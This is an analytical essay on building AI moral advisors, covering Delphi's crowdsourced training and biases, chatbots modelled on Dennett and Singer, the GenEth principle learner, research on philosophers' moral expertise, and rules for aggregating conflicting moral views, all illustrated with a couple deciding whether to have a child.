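Jiang and colleagues describe their annotators, who came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk site, as mainly educated, white and American. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) add in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* that American workers on the site tend to be younger, poorer and more liberal than the US population.

Fraser and her co-authors gave Delphi adapted versions of questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's moral outlook. Its answers put care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity, a pattern common among American liberals. They also favoured treating everyone's welfare as equally important and rejected every statement that allowed harming someone for the greater good. Delphi's answers resembled the views of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, a group similar to the people who had supplied its training data.

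The model's judgements did not match people's perfectly. Delphi approved of diverting a runaway streetcar so that it kills one worker instead of five, which conflicts with its answers on harm. It also labelled as wrong 11 of 16 acts that human respondents had found strange but hardly immoral, including putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad.

Delphi accounts for some cultural differences but misses others. It returned "normal" for greeting someone in France with a kiss on the cheek and "rude" for doing the same in Vietnam, which is reasonable. But it also returned "normal" for eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka, where people consider this unclean and offensive. A user unfamiliar with the custom would probably not notice the mistake.

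To measure prejudice, the team combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". The team counted any disagreement as evidence of bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, about 105. It made no errors on gender or sexual orientation, and did worst on poor, homeless and lower-class people and on people from places such as North Korea and the Middle East. Delphi may have misread some statements, because "homeless people have the right to equal pay" could describe how the world is or how it ought to be. When the team changed "have" to "should have", the failure rate fell to 0.2%.

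The team then tried to correct the bias with more data. It chose about 78,000 questions that the public had typed into Delphi's website, many of them about race, gender or other identities, and asked at least three crowdworkers to check the answer to each. After training on the corrections, the new version, Delphi+, failed on 0.7% of the original statements. The failure rate fell from 6.1% to 2.0% for identities based on social class and wealth, but rose from 0.2% to 0.4% for religion.

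Crowdworkers supplied the corrections, but the researchers decided which subjects needed correcting and chose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as the standard. Counting opinions in the Norm Bank could not have produced that standard, because a count does not distinguish common prejudices from other common views.

### What the public found

AI2 (2021) reported that Delphi's website received millions of inputs in its first few weeks, and Jiang, Hwang and colleagues' *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) later put the total at over four million. Users quickly found answers that no sensible adviser would give. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, an early version rated it immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed one's children and "okay" to commit genocide if it created jobs. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022) found that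 Delphi rated it acceptable to tell a Christian that God does not exist but wrong to tell a Muslim the same. It rated practising the drums as fine at noon and at 12.15 but rude at 12.30.

Many of these errors probably arose because Delphi had learned which words tend to go with approval or disapproval. "Creates jobs" usually appears in descriptions of good things and "violently" in descriptions of bad ones. A current chatbot would almost certainly avoid these particular mistakes.

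Better language understanding would not solve Delphi's problem with abortion. Fraser and colleagues note that for "aborting a baby" an early version returned "It's murder", while version 1.0.4 returned "It's acceptable". In a 2021 Pew Research Center poll, 59% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% said it should be illegal in all or most cases. A user could not have learned from either answer that the country was divided. People who asked before and after the update would have received opposite verdicts, even though public opinion had hardly changed between versions.

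The website eventually carried a warning that Delphi extrapolated its answers from a survey of American crowdworkers and that some might be offensive. Even so, according to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*, the way AI2 presented Delphi led many people to assume that it was meant to replace humans as judges of right and wrong. Yejin Choi, who led the project, called this response irrational. It was at least understandable, since Delphi answered people's moral questions with verdicts.

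### Rawls's procedure and why Rawls revised it

Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for starting from examples rather than principles. First, principles conflict in real situations. Someone who lies to protect a loved one's feelings obeys the rule against hurting loved ones but breaks the rule against lying. Second, researchers who choose the principles have to rely heavily on their own values, and they have less to decide if they start from a large collection of other people's judgements.

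Jiang and colleagues trace the approach to a 1951 paper by the philosopher John Rawls, which outlined a "decision procedure for ethics". As they describe it, an investigator would put many moral cases to many people and look for patterns in the answers, which would reveal the values behind them. Rawls never carried this out, but they argue that crowdsourcing and neural networks now make it possible on a large scale.

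Rawls was more selective about whose moral judgements counted than a comparison with crowdsourcing suggests. "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951) relied on "competent judges", people of normal intelligence who know the relevant facts, are willing to reconsider their views and can sympathise with the interests at stake. It used only their considered judgements, meaning those they felt sure about and had reached after careful inquiry, with nothing to gain from the answer. A crowdworker who labels one-line situations for a small fee has no stake in the answer, but hardly has time for careful inquiry.

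Even ideal judges can share a prejudice, and a method that looks for patterns in their judgements will then find that prejudice. According to Jiang and colleagues, this is why Rawls amended the procedure in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where ethics has to "work from both ends". In the amended method, called reflective equilibrium, people start with judgements about cases and look for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they may revise either one, and they continue until the two fit together.

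Suppose Ann thinks it would be wrong to fly to Spain for a weekend but fine for her sister to have a baby. She tries the principle that people should avoid any emissions they can. This explains her view of the flight, but it also implies that having the baby would be wrong. She could change her mind about the baby or narrow the principle to forbid only emissions for minor pleasures. She would then test the narrower principle on other cases, such as a very large house or a fifth child, and might have to revise it again.

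Delphi carries out only the first part of reflective equilibrium, as its makers acknowledge. The Norm Bank can contain both a judgement in favour of equal rights and one that would deny them to homeless people, a contradiction that a person would have to resolve. Delphi+ and a later hybrid version that adds explicit moral rules are attempts to supply the missing part. But somebody has to choose the rules, which brings back much of the discretion that the researchers had hoped to avoid. Reflective equilibrium also doesn't guarantee sound moral views, because a community's principles and judgements could fit together while sharing the same prejudice.

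### From common opinion to what is right

An app that learned from common opinion and tells Ann and Greg what to do relies on an inference like this:

1. Most people judge that X is wrong.
2. Such judgements are reliable evidence of what is wrong.
3. So X is probably wrong.

Delphi's test scores are evidence only of how well it predicts the moral judgements of most people similar to its annotators. Showing that those judgements are reliable requires a separate argument.

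The best-known argument for trusting a majority is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem. It applies when a group decides by majority between two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose that each judge is right 60% of the time and that they judge independently, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. With three judges, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 101 judges, the figure is about 98%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows.

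If this held for moral questions, a dataset with hundreds of thousands of judgements would be an excellent guide. But the theorem also implies that when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority verdict of three judges is right 35.2% of the time, and that of 101 judges about 2% of the time.

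So the makers of an advisor need to know whether people tend to be right about the kind of question at hand, which they can't learn from the theorem. McGrath's problem applies here too, because nobody can check a crowd's moral accuracy without making moral judgements of their own. People are surely right that torturing cats is wrong, but many were once wrong about slavery. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, also point to twentieth-century homophobia and the hostility to Roma people that majorities in some parts of Europe hold today.

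Shared prejudice also breaks the assumption of independence, even when people are right more often than not. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on four fifths of moral questions, but only 20% of the time on the remaining fifth because of a common prejudice. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall. The majority verdict of 101 such judges will be right on almost all of the ordinary questions and wrong on almost all of those the prejudice affects, so it will be right about 80% of the time, instead of the 98% expected if their errors were independent. Adding a million judges from the same population would not improve that figure. The judges would also agree about as strongly when wrong as when right, so the size of the majority would not help identify the errors.

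The Norm Bank is vulnerable to this problem because its annotators have so much in common. Its size does little to help, because five entries made from one worker's rule of thumb still reflect only one person's judgement.

Agreement between very different groups is better evidence than agreement within one group, because different groups are less likely to share blind spots. Jiang and colleagues cite research in law, anthropology and psychology that found important similarities between the moral systems of different societies. An advisor could reasonably give more weight to a judgement that most societies share than to one common only among American crowdworkers. But nearly everyone may share some biases. Ann and Greg's question is partly about harm to people who will live in 2100, and researchers can't survey them.

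*Can machines learn morality?* mentions a similar argument based on averages. If many people guess how many marbles are in a jar, the average is often closer to the truth than a single guess. Someone who believes in objective moral truth could hope that pooled moral judgements work the same way. The paper does not commit to this view, and adds that people who reject objective moral truth could treat the judgements as raw material for a morality that humans construct.

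Talat and colleagues reject the analogy, using the well-known contest in which the average guess at an ox's weight came very close to the real figure. They argue that anyone can check an ox's weight, whereas morality offers no single, checkable answer. This is a strong objection to treating the average as correct. It is a weaker objection to the theorem, which requires that a right answer exists but not that anyone can look it up. Without a way to check, however, people can't tell whether the crowd is more like the 60% judges or the 40% ones.

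### Describing opinions and giving advice

The broader dispute is whether Delphi's verdicts describe moral opinion or prescribe conduct. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), the first version of the critique by Talat and colleagues, objected that Delphi's makers had trained it "to output moral prescriptions". In the 2022 version, Talat and colleagues argue that a survey finding that most people disapprove of something describes their opinion, but a system that returns "it's wrong" prescribes, because it ranks one action below another. They add that such a system creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers intend.

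Talat and colleagues also criticise the data. Delphi returned "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but not immoral. It gave the same "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee while pregnant and for drinking coffee as a Mormon, although the first concerns health and the second religious rules. Their deepest objection is that societies work out their ethics through debate. Campaigners against slavery had to argue with the common opinion of their day, and a system that presents today's common opinion as the answer leaves nobody to argue with. They also object that the crowdworkers don't know what verdicts the system will derive from their work, and that the system can't be held responsible. Talat and colleagues therefore consider such systems unsafe at any level of accuracy.

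Delphi's makers replied in a later version of *Can machines learn morality?* that Delphi describes people's moral opinions and does not prescribe conduct. They compare it to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions from many countries since 1981 without endorsing them. Claiming that everyone should follow the common opinions Delphi predicts would take further arguments, which they do not offer.

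Delphi's makers also answer the charge that a system trained on conflicting judgements must contradict itself. They point out that scientists reach consistent theories from measurements that disagree, and that reflective equilibrium also starts from conflicting judgements. They are right that conflict in the data is no reason to abandon the approach. But scientists and philosophers then work to resolve the conflict, and Delphi, as its makers admit, does not resolve it in the way those methods require. Fraser and colleagues found that Delphi could disagree with two opposite statements about whether following tradition can be wrong.

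The comparison with a survey is only partly convincing. A World Values Survey report gives the country and the share of people who hold each view, while Delphi returns only "it's rude". Even AI2 described Delphi in a newsletter as "capable of suggesting moral judgments", which sounds more like advice than a survey. However, Talat and colleagues go too far in saying that providing a moral judgement is prescriptive regardless of context. A program that reproduced the opinions of Victorian factory owners for a history class would give moral judgements without recommending them. Delphi's makers could have made their intention much clearer by having it return "most American crowdworkers would call this rude".

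The makers of Ann and Greg's app can't likewise reply that it only predicts opinion. The couple ask what they should do, and the app recommends that they remain childless. That is a prescription, and a disclaimer in the small print would contradict the app's purpose. Delphi's makers also distinguish predicting opinion from giving advice. They wrote in the earlier paper that nobody should use Delphi for ethical advice, and in 2025 Jiang and colleagues said that it was "certainly" not ready to be an authoritative guide to everyday decisions. They left open whether a better successor might one day give advice.

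Anyone who builds a successor to Delphi has to argue that common opinion is evidence of what is right, which Delphi's makers did not do. This may not be difficult for many everyday questions. If someone asks whether it would be rude to skip a friend's wedding for a football match, common opinion is very good evidence, because rudeness depends largely on what people in that society take offence at. Common opinion is much weaker evidence on questions about slavery in 1800, or about future generations now. An advisor could rely on it with confidence for the wedding question and treat it as one consideration among several for the harder ones.

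The app could also present the opinions as opinions. It might show Ann and Greg that most people surveyed in Britain see nothing wrong with having one child, along with who was asked and how many disagreed. If they feel guilty partly because they assume everyone they know would disapprove, this could help. They still wouldn't know whether most people have thought enough about the climate.

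## Learning from ethics articles and from ethicists

Møller's app also learned from ethics articles, in which ethicists have to give reasons, draw distinctions and answer objections. A crowdworker's label such as "it's rude" records only an opinion. An article on climate change and having children might distinguish a first child from a fourth, or a child's own emissions from those of later generations, and explain why the difference matters. If Ann and Greg dislike the conclusion, they can look for the step they reject. They can also check whether the argument applies to them, since an argument that assumes a family flies every summer may not hold for one that never flies.

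Articles have drawbacks too. Philosophers mostly write about types of action or simplified cases, so few articles reach a verdict on a situation like a particular user's. Philosophers also often disagree with each other. And articles say little about ordinary life. The literature on abortion and euthanasia is enormous, but there is probably no article on running a blender at 5am, a case that one of Delphi's crowdworkers judged.

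A developer can fine-tune a model on philosophers' texts, or have a search program retrieve passages from them when a user asks a question. A developer can instead extract principles from ethicists' decisions about particular cases.

### Fine-tuning on Daniel Dennett's works

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher best known for writing about the mind. Unlike Delphi, which was trained on situations paired with verdicts, this model learned to continue passages of Dennett's prose as he had.

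The researchers then asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions. They collected four of the model's answers to each question, without choosing the best ones, and asked 425 people to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, although the researchers had expected 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants were close to chance.

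This test measures how much the answers resemble Dennett's, not whether they state his views correctly. Dennett thought most of the model's answers were pretty good, but that a few were nonsense or plainly got his views wrong. The danger for moral advice is that a user could act on a position no philosopher has defended while believing it came from an eminent one.

*From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how researchers use language models, still uses the Dennett model as its example of machine-written philosophy, although that model is based on GPT-3, which is long out of date. A current model would probably misstate Dennett's views less often, but readers would find the remaining errors harder to spot.

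A model fine-tuned on many ethicists might also produce a fluent mixture of positions that none of them would accept. Philosophers spend pages setting out views that they go on to reject, and the model learns to predict those pages as well.

### Retrieving Peter Singer's writings

Peter Singer is a utilitarian philosopher known for *Animal Liberation* and for arguing that people in rich countries should give much more to the poor. *Sentience and Beyond*, by Ghose, Häyry and Singer, describes Peter Singer AI, a public chatbot that Sankalpa Ghose built with Singer's help. Ghose's team gathered Singer's writings, talks and interview transcripts into a library. In a system of this kind, a program turns each passage and the user's question into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. It then finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and gives them to a language model,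 which writes the answer. The team can add a new article to the library without retraining the model.

Ghose also wrote instructions about the chatbot's character, manner, priority topics and safety limits. The team tried out suggested topics such as "How much should I give?" and "Advise me", and asked Singer whether he would give similar answers. After tests with colleagues and a mailing list, they opened the chatbot to everyone in autumn 2024. By December, users in 100 countries had sent more than 70,000 messages, some asking for advice on personal decisions. Singer's *Introducing Peter Singer AI* presents the chatbot as a Socratic guide to reflection. Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (2025) notes that it is meant for "experimental and educational purposes only".

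Ghose and his co-authors give no accuracy figures. Their evidence is a long interview with the chatbot by the Finnish philosopher Matti Häyry, followed by Singer's comments. Most of the interview was about whether a tiny roundworm can suffer. Singer thought the chatbot got nothing badly wrong, but he was puzzled that it brought up the precautionary principle, which he does not regard as an independent principle. He would also have said more clearly that a creature with a few hundred neurons is unlikely to feel pain. He found the chatbot less ready than he is to state a firm opinion or argue back.

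In BMJ's *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?* (2025), Häyry asks whether the chatbot might be right, and Singer wrong, about what Singer's published work implies. The question is fair because authors can misjudge what follows from their own arguments. Singer's approval is therefore an imperfect test of the chatbot's answers. He can say whether an answer matches his current views, but someone seeking advice needs to know which answer has the better argument.

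One exchange came close to Ann and Greg's question. Häyry is an antinatalist, someone who thinks people should not have children, and his reason is suffering rather than the climate. He suggested that people could refrain from having a planned child because the child might suffer. The chatbot replied that considering such things fits utilitarian principles and is a thoughtful step. Singer would have objected to the theory behind Häyry's view, negative utilitarianism, which counts only the reduction of suffering. Taken strictly, it forbids giving one person a pinprick to make billions much happier. A couple who got the same answer might conclude that Singer favours childlessness, although he had told Häyry that he was sorry to hear of his antinatalism.

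Ghose attributes the lack of argument to an instruction that the chatbot should give "excellent, friendly and efficient replies at all times". So an instruction about tone can keep an important objection out of the answer, even when the library contains the right texts.

### Extracting principles from an ethicist's decisions

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that learns from ethicists' judgements about cases rather than from their publications. An ethicist enters a case with two possible actions, says which is better and lists the features that matter. Each action gets a score for how far it satisfies or violates the duty attached to each feature.

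The main example is a car that can take control from its driver. In one case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The ethicist lists three duties: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. On these duties, taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers leaving the driver alone, so the program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's. It stores the result, (0, 0, 2), as a correct preference and the reverse, (0, 0, −2), as a mistaken one.

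The program starts with a principle that accepts every preference, then tightens it until it accepts all the correct ones and none of the mistaken ones. After this case, the principle is that an action is preferable if it scores no more than one point worse on autonomy.

In the next case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist wants the car to take control. The difference is (0, 2, −2), so taking control would not be preferable under the current principle because autonomy falls by two points. The program therefore adds an alternative, and an action is now preferable if it scores at least one point better on staying in lane, or no more than one point worse on both staying in lane and autonomy. Later cases add speeding and harm to people. After six cases, the principle is roughly that the car should prevent collisions and harm, stay in its lane, and stop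 the driver from speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life.

If the ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to find a feature or a difference of degree that distinguishes the cases. This is a part of reflective equilibrium that Delphi does not perform. The program can also trace each clause of a principle back to the cases that produced it.

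To test GenEth, the Andersons put 28 questions to five ethicists. The questions covered driving, search and rescue, reminding patients to take medication, and whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. But the program had already learned from 60% of the cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person's answers, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or 85%. The ethicists disagreed most about the patient who refuses treatment, the question that most resembles a real moral dilemma.

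The test is now outdated, and so is entering cases by hand, since a current language model could probably suggest features and scores from a plain description. More recently, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compares how expert a model and an ethicist seem to readers, which doesn't establish whether either is right.

The Andersons think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree, which would exclude Ann and Greg's question. But GenEth could still help the couple, because it shows whether ethicists disagree about which features matter, how strongly each is present, or how much weight it deserves. Two ethicists might give a child's emissions the same score and differ only over the wish for a family. The couple would then know what to think about next. They would also see that someone had to decide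 whether to score their longing for a child as one point or two.

### Whether ethicists judge better than other people

Learning from ethicists makes most sense if they are better moral judges than the crowdworkers who trained Delphi. *An empirical perspective on moral expertise* (2022), a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe moral expertise exists and think philosophical training helps people acquire it. They disagree about what it consists of, and they have a stake in believing that their own training helps.

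Good judges should not be swayed by irrelevant details, such as which of two cases they read first. But in experiments reported in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that order affected philosophers about as much as other people.

*Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) describes a larger experiment that tested philosophers under favourable conditions. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two versions of the trolley problem, which most philosophers know well. In one version, someone diverts a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, someone pushes a person into its path or drops them there through a trapdoor.

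Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two actions as equally good or bad when the diversion came first, and 56% did so when it came second. The shift among the other philosophers was smaller, from 42% to 52%, but the difference between these groups could be due to chance. Half of all participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the other half, but the order affected them just as much.

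Wording mattered even more. Participants read about a disease expected to kill 800 people or about a similar nuclear accident. In the disease case, they chose between saving 200 people for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the text described the outcomes as lives saved, and 79% chose it when the text described the same outcomes as deaths. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%.

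Horvath and Wiegmann later tested five such effects in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* and also found no significant overall difference between ethicists and laypeople. Ethicists did better in one case, where describing an action as saving five swimmers or as killing a fisherman swayed only the laypeople. But Horvath and Wiegmann told a reader that this result would not survive a correction for testing several effects at once. They also found no sign, in either group, of the tendency Tobia et al. had reported in philosophers to judge their own actions differently from other people's.

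These experiments are good evidence against treating an ethicist's quick verdict as special. They provide less evidence about articles, which authors revise for months and which colleagues and referees criticise before publication. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 experiment suggested that the order of cases could also influence which general principles philosophers endorsed. That would be more worrying for articles, but the effect did not reappear in 2015. The 2015 paper also cites evidence that philosophers do unusually well on problems with tempting wrong answers, and that philosophy graduate students evaluate arguments better than comparison groups.

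An advisor therefore has better reason to learn ethicists' arguments than to copy their verdicts. But even a careful argument can begin as a rationalisation. Häyry told the Singer chatbot that he and his partner decided not to have children, and that he then developed a philosophy "to legitimize that stand". Readers can still assess his arguments on their merits, but the fact that he reached that conclusion is weak evidence for it.

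### How far ethicists agree

Even if ethicists were excellent judges, an advisor could follow them only where they agree. The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked philosophers for their views on 100 questions, and 1,785 of the 7,685 invited (23%) completed it. The table shows the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer, and respondents could choose more than one. Deontology bases ethics on duties and rights, consequentialism judges actions by their results, and virtue ethics starts from good character.

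| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Best general theory of ethics | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Eating animals | Meat is permissible 48%, only products such as milk and eggs 26%, neither 18% |
| Pushing one man off a bridge to save five people | Don't push 56%, push 22% |
| Diverting a trolley to kill one person instead of five | Divert 63%, don't divert 13% |
| Abortion in the first three months | Permissible 82%, impermissible 13% |
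| Capital punishment | Impermissible 75%, permissible 18% |

Philosophers agree much more about abortion and capital punishment than about which ethical theory is right. So an advisor could report a strong majority view on some practical questions without first choosing a theory, although a strong majority doesn't prove the view correct. On other questions it would have to take sides. Myers and Everett point out that when theories recommend incompatible actions, it is far from clear which theory developers should use as the standard.

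None of the 100 questions was about whether people should have children. One was about whether environmental ethics should centre on human beings, and 42% of philosophers were in favour and 51% against. The answer could affect Ann and Greg's decision, because if only human interests matter, the loss of a forest counts against having a child only as far as it harms people.

### How the choice of literature tilts the advice

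The survey also suggests whose views an English-language database would contain. Outside six mainly English-speaking countries, its organisers invited only philosophers who publish in English. Of those who completed it, 1,004 worked in the United States and 1,430 said they belonged to the analytic tradition, which dominates philosophy departments there. When asked which dead philosophers they identified with, 238 named Aristotle and 7 named Confucius. The organisers acknowledged a bias towards traditional English-language topics.

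The ethical tradition an app learns from could easily change its advice about having children. The Confucian philosopher Mencius held that leaving no descendants was the worst way of failing one's parents. An app trained mainly on recent English-language articles might never mention duties to one's parents, even to a user to whom those duties mattered a great deal.

Ethicists may also be stricter than the people they advise. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) compared 198 ethics professors with other philosophers and with professors in other departments and found the ethicists expressed somewhat stricter standards on some issues.

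Publication adds another distortion. Journal editors want original arguments, so it is hard to publish an article defending what nearly everyone already believes. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 ethicists see nothing wrong with a couple having one child, and 100 disagree. If 5 of the 900 and 20 of the 100 each publish an article, 80% of the articles will oppose a view that 90% of ethicists hold. An app that counted articles as votes could therefore mistake the minority view for the majority view.

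The published arguments about climate and procreation show how much the app's advice depends on which articles it finds. *Reproduction and the Carbon Legacies of Individuals* (Paul Murtaugh and Michael Schlax, 2009) assigns each parent half of a child's emissions, a quarter of each grandchild's, and so on. By this method, a child in a rich country can add more to a parent's total emissions than the parent's own lifetime of consumption. An app that retrieved this paper would find a strong argument for advising Ann and Greg to remain childless.

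Felix Pinkert and Martin Sticker object in *Procreation, Footprint and Responsibility for Climate Change* (2021) that this method counts the same emissions twice. If Ann and Greg's grown-up daughter flies to Rome, the flight counts fully towards her own footprint and half towards each of her parents'. An app that found only this article might tell the couple that their guilt is based on a counting mistake. Sarah Conly takes a position between the two in *One Child* (2016), arguing that nobody has a right to more than one child. A careless summary could describe her book as "against having children", although her argument allows the one child that Ann and Greg want.

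An advisor built on a single author has the same problem, but more visibly. According to The New World, some disability campaigners think Singer's views on aborting foetuses with abnormalities undermine the dignity of disabled people. Expectant parents who asked his chatbot about a test result would be consulting one side of a bitter dispute. Prindle Institute (2025) suggests that people who find Singer's views repugnant would rather consult an AI version of someone else, such as Socrates or Mary Wollstonecraft. They would at least know whose views they were getting, whereas Ann and Greg can't tell which way their app leans, because it draws on a large database of articles without naming their authors.

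The app's makers could reduce the tilt by searching separately for the best arguments on each side, including older work and work in other languages, instead of taking the passages that most resemble the question. They could also have the app flag arguments that have drawn serious published objections. Ann and Greg would then learn that philosophers dispute how to count a child's emissions, and that some who worry about the climate still don't conclude that a couple should have no children.

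## Combining conflicting moral views into one recommendation

An app that has found good arguments on every side of Ann and Greg's question still needs an aggregation rule to turn them into one answer. The right kind of rule depends on whether two people disagree, as when Ann thinks they should have a child and Greg thinks they should not, or one person is uncertain, as when Ann can't decide whether a wish for a family outweighs harm to the climate. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) illustrates such uncertainty with Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows all the facts about the nets but doesn't know whether she has to buy them, because she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers.

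A rule for resolving disagreement takes each person's ranking or ratings of the options and returns a choice for the group. Suppose Ann rates having a child 9, adopting 6 and remaining childless 2, and Greg rates them 3, 5 and 7. Adding the ratings favours having a child, with 12 points against 11 for adopting and 9 for remaining childless. Counting only the less satisfied partner's rating of each option favours adopting, with 5 points against 3 for having a child and 2 for remaining childless. Both rules are reasonable, and the ratings give no reason to prefer either.

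A rule for moral uncertainty takes one person's credence in each moral theory (how likely they think it is to be true) and each theory's assessment of the options, then returns the option that makes most sense given those credences. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) distinguish this task from combining different people's views. They object that developers who can't settle a moral question often poll people instead, which only moves the moral choices into the polling procedure, where they are harder to see.

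The two tasks are easy to confuse because developers often treat the share of people who hold a theory as the credence it deserves. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) explicitly adopts this assumption. It gives an app a convenient source of credences, but if 37% of philosophers favoured virtue ethics in the PhilPapers survey, that doesn't mean virtue ethics has a 37% chance of being true. The share could fall because some of the theory's supporters retired, which would be no evidence against it.

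### Expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and his co-authors use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons a theory gives for choosing an option. Suppose Ann and Greg take three moral views seriously and agree on how likely each is to be correct. View 1 holds that a family is one of the greatest goods in life and that one child makes little difference to the climate. View 2 holds that people must not add avoidable emissions. View 3 holds that people should above all help those already in need, such as children without parents. The numbers in the table are invented.

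| | Credence | Have a child | Adopt | Remain childless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 0.45 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| View 2 | 0.35 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| View 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The simplest rule is to follow the most likely view, which here means having a child. But its recommendation depends on how one counts views. Suppose the couple notice that view 1 comes in two versions, one based on the value of family life and one on the right to found a family, and split their credence in view 1 equally between the two. Each version now has a credence of 0.225, so view 2 becomes the most likely view and the app recommends remaining childless, even though the couple are as confident as before that having a child is best.

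The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman reply that two theories count as one if a person is certain that they will never recommend different things. MacAskill and colleagues respond with the example of Tracy, who has a 2% credence in utilitarianism and a 1% credence in each of 98 theories that give extra weight to the worse off. All 98 oppose utilitarianism in the decision she faces, but they count separately because they differ from one another in rare cases. Tracy therefore has to follow utilitarianism, even though she is 98% sure it is wrong.

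A better rule is to choose the option most likely to be right. It gives the same answer however the couple divide up their views, and in their case it again favours having a child, which has a 45% chance of being right. But the rule doesn't account for how much is at stake. Having a child scores 0 on views 2 and 3, while adopting scores at least 7 on every view.

Expected choiceworthiness takes the stakes into account. The app multiplies each view's score for an option by the couple's credence in that view, then adds the results:

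- Have a child: 0.45 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.20 × 0 = 4.5
- Adopt: 0.45 × 8 + 0.35 × 7 + 0.20 × 10 = 8.05
- Remain childless: 0.45 × 0 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.20 × 4 = 4.3

The app would recommend adopting, although only the least likely view ranks it first.

The main argument for this rule is that people already handle ordinary uncertainty this way. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of pi should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7, even though the digit is fixed. In another of the book's examples, Sophie wonders whether to eat chicken. She is sure that eating a person would be wrong but unsure whether a chicken counts as one, and she can't tell whether she lacks facts about what chickens experience or is unclear about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding what to eat. The argument seems right,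 but MacAskill and his co-authors apply it only where the theories' scores are comparable, and often it isn't obvious that they are.

### Comparing one theory's scores with another's

Suppose view 2's stakes count ten times as much, so its scores become 0, 70 and 100. The totals are then 4.5 for having a child, 30.1 for adopting and 35.8 for remaining childless, and the recommendation changes. But view 2 still ranks the options in the same order, and adopting is still seven tenths of the way from its worst option to its best. A view's scores show how the gaps between options compare in size on that view, but not how they compare with the gaps on another view.

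With these numbers, the recommendation switches from adopting to remaining childless once the multiplier passes about 4.6. Ann and Greg would therefore have to ask whether avoidable emissions, if view 2 is true, matter more than 4.6 times as much as missing out on a family does if view 1 is true. Philosophers dispute whether such questions have answers, though MacAskill and colleagues think they often do. Even so, an app's makers would have to choose the multiplier themselves because they couldn't look it up, and a couple who saw only the recommendation wouldn't know that it depended on that choice.

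A theory with enormous stakes can also determine the decision even when it has very little credence. Suppose the couple give 1% credence to a religious duty to have children and scale down their other credences to make room. The duty scores having a child at 1,000 and the other options at 0. Having a child now then totals about 14.5 and adopting about 8, so a duty that the couple are 99% sure doesn't exist decides the matter. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

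One remedy is to put every theory's scores on the same scale before adding them. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) built a working system that does this, described in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*. They fine-tuned copies of DeBERTa, a small language model by today's standards, on the parts of the ETHICS dataset that deal with utilitarianism, deontology and virtue. Each model scores the possible actions, and the program divides its scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they are spread. It then adds the results, giving the three theories equal credence. If the couple's app did the same, adopting would total about 1.9 and the other two options just over 1. Multiplying view 2's scores by ten would not change these totals, because the standard deviation would also grow tenfold.

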